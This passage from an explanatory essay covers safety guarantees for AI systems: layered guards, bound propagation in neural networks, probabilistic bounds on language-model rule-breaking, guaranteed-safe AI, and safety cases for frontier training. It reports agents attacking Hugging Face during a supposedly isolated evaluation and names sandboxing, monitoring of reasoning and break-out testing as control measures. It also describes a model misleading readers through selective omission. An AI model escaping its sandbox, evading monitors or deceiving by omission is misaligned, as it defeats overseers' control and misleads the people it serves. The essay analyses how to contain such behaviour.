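Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers, as in nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and an assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, a second AI system with its own perception could catch most of the first one's mistakes, so that the crude emergency guard rarely has to act. They call it naive to multiply the layers' failure rates, which would imply that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases fail together only once in 100 million. Some situations are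 hard for any system to interpret, so both may fail in the same ones.

The finance assistant's gateway resembles the drone's guard because it needs only the payee, amount and date. Deciding whether an invoice is genuine is more like recognising a pedestrian. Adding a language model to look for signs of fraud would probably prevent many false payments, but the guarantee would still come from the gateway alone.

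Designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track instead of among other traffic. Similarly, designers can give a software agent a few typed tools instead of a general shell.

### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

A single emergency guard has to suit every road, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. In slow traffic, a guard could use forward radar and the brakes. On a motorway, another guard could use cameras to look further ahead and reduce the speed instead. A detector would choose the guard for the current conditions, so a mistake by the detector could leave the car with the wrong protection.

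Some limits are easy to detect. For example, a program can read the currency field of an invoice and send any invoice not in euros to a clerk. It is much harder to detect that an invoice differs in some relevant way from the ones used in testing, because nobody has a list of which differences matter.

A system can predict what its sensors will report and treat a large error as a sign that something is wrong. If a vehicle that a self-driving car has been following suddenly disappears from view, a slower process can infer that another vehicle is hiding it and slow the car down. But the predictions come from a learned model, which may have its own blind spots. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a system that can't recognise white trucks against clouds predicts a scene without a truck, and its sensors appear to confirm the prediction until the car crashes.

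How much detection helps also depends on the fallback. The finance assistant can leave a doubtful invoice for a clerk with little harm, so its detector can be cautious even if it raises many false alarms. A car at high speed has no equally harmless option, and stopping in the wrong place creates a new danger.

### Verifying the model instead

Researchers also try to prove things about the learned component itself. For a neural network, they can specify a range of inputs and calculate the range of possible outputs. Take one artificial neuron that computes

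```
max(0, 2x − y)
```

If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. A program can pass such ranges through the whole network. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for any other label, no image in the input range can change the classification.

The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer because the calculation allows combinations of values that can't occur together. In a large network, they often become too wide to prove anything. An exact method can treat each neuron's zero and positive cases separately, but 300 neurons then require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby judged that robustness could so far be guaranteed only for relatively simple systems, not for a self-driving car's object detector.

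They also point out that robustness is the wrong goal, because a network can be proven to give the same answer when an image changes slightly and still be wrong. To verify that the network perceives accurately, someone would have to define in logic which images show a pedestrian, and that definition would make the network largely unnecessary.

Recent methods calculate how often a language model breaks a rule. Moon and Varshney describe three such methods. BEAVER (2025) computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that a model's answer satisfies a safety property such as "reveal no personal data". It can do this because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a program explores the possible answers to one prompt and finds that 90% of the probability belongs to complete answers without personal data, 6% to partial answers that already contain some, and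 4% to answers it has not explored. The probability of an acceptable answer is then between 90% and 94%.

C³LLM (2026) samples whole conversations to calculate a confidence interval for the risk, and it finds failures that single-question tests miss. Lumos (2026) is a language for describing the range of prompts such a test should cover, including images for driving systems.

These results help estimate how often a gateway will have to intervene, but they apply only to particular prompts or a particular distribution of prompts, and an attacker can write a prompt outside that distribution. Moon and Varshney compare methods that include adversarial testing, alignment training and interpretability. None of the methods that act on the model itself can guarantee that a system will never do a given thing, whatever the model tries.

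But an action boundary can't replace work on the model, because many important properties don't concern actions. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and non-deception from their method for this reason. Suppose the planning model writes to a manager, "Dupont confirmed the new account number by phone." The message goes to a permitted recipient and contains no payroll data, so it passes every check. The checks can't establish whether the message is true, because a phone call produces no event at the boundary.

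The company could restrict such messages to fixed forms filled in from its phone records. The messages would then be as reliable as the records, but the assistant could no longer explain anything unusual. The restriction would still not rule out manipulation, because manipulation depends on the effect on the reader. For example, a model could mislead the reader without writing anything false by giving three accurate reasons to pay an invoice and omitting the one reason not to.

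### Guaranteed-safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme that covers the AI, its surroundings and the wanted property together. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed-safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes what the system's actions do to its environment, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be an upper limit on a probability:

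```
P( violation of the specification, according to the world model ) ≤ p
```

The drone is a small example. Its world model consists of the speed, braking, delay and wind, its specification is that it must not cross the fence, and the calculation of 65 metres serves as the verifier. If the wind exceeds the limit on at most one flight in 10,000 and the other figures are right, the probability of crossing the fence is at most one in 10,000 per flight.

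In the three-premise argument, the world model is supposed to link permitted events to the state of the world. This is also where the programme is most open to criticism. Bloomfield and Rushby consider identifying what a system may assume about its environment to be often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering, even for conventional systems. For a specification such as "the AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon", the world model would have to cover laboratories, markets and human intentions. If the world model is wrong, even a flawless proof can fail to establish anything about the real world. Errors in the model are more likely to matter when a capable AI searches for the best plan that the model counts as safe, since a plan may look good precisely because the model has left out its worst effect.

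*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* addresses part of this. It does not require a complete world model, and the detail needed depends on the specification and how the system is used. When an action's effects are uncertain, the model should overestimate them if it can, and the guarantee may rest on several models instead of one. This works well for the drone, where an engineer can assume the worst permitted wind. For a general assistant, a sufficiently pessimistic model would treat almost any email as possibly harmful, so the verifier would approve very little.

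Dalrymple later led a research programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Another obstacle his group identified was the amount of expert labour needed to write specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney present their use of language models for this task as a response to that obstacle. Their success with PocketFlow suggests that the work may come to need much less expert labour, at least for small programs. But they proved a rule about events at the boundary and needed no model of the world beyond it, so their result does not answer the harder objection.

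### Boundaries in safety cases

Where a complete proof is out of reach, engineers combine proofs with other evidence. A safety case, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it, is a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. For the claim that the finance assistant can't cost the company more than €100,000 a day in payments, the case might look like this:

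| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway enforces €5,000 per supplier per day | machine-checked proof | an error in the specification |
| The assistant has no other route to the bank | design of the network, attempted break-ins | a forgotten password in a shared folder |
| The list never has more than 20 suppliers | a check in the list software, audits | a clerk who can switch the check off |

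An enforced boundary shortens this case because the case needs no claim about the planning model's intentions. Most of the remaining work is in the second row, where the evidence is practical rather than mathematical. Bloomfield and Rushby add that engineers must show that anything in the system not called for by a requirement is harmless. For an agent, that would include unrequested tools that came with the framework.

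AI companies have begun to apply the idea to models that are still in training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

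Enforced boundaries are one of three technical parts of the proposal, alongside alignment training and monitoring. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest summary. Under the proposal, developers should secure both the sandbox and the infrastructure that hosts it, continually attack both to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissent, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, the company should start a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

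That last rule is there because complete mediation is an assumption that can fail at any time. It failed for OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, concludes from the incident that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and a closed network, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors the models' reasoning and actions. This monitoring works only if a model's reasoning reveals what it is doing, a learned property that OpenAI measures but cannot enforce.

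Some critics doubt that such layers add up to a safety case. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes OpenAI's list but does not think that completing it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements under commercial pressure, and companies could continue dangerous work with the reviewers' approval. He also objects that blocking a deployment does not stop anyone from stealing a company's research.

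Westover's argument is much weaker against a narrow claim about a narrow system. The finance assistant's case would still hold if the planning model were hostile, because the harm in question is a sum of money and all of it passes through one gateway. For a model that can find unknown flaws in its own sandbox, the second premise is in doubt, and nobody has reduced "serious harm" to a quantity that a gateway could add up.
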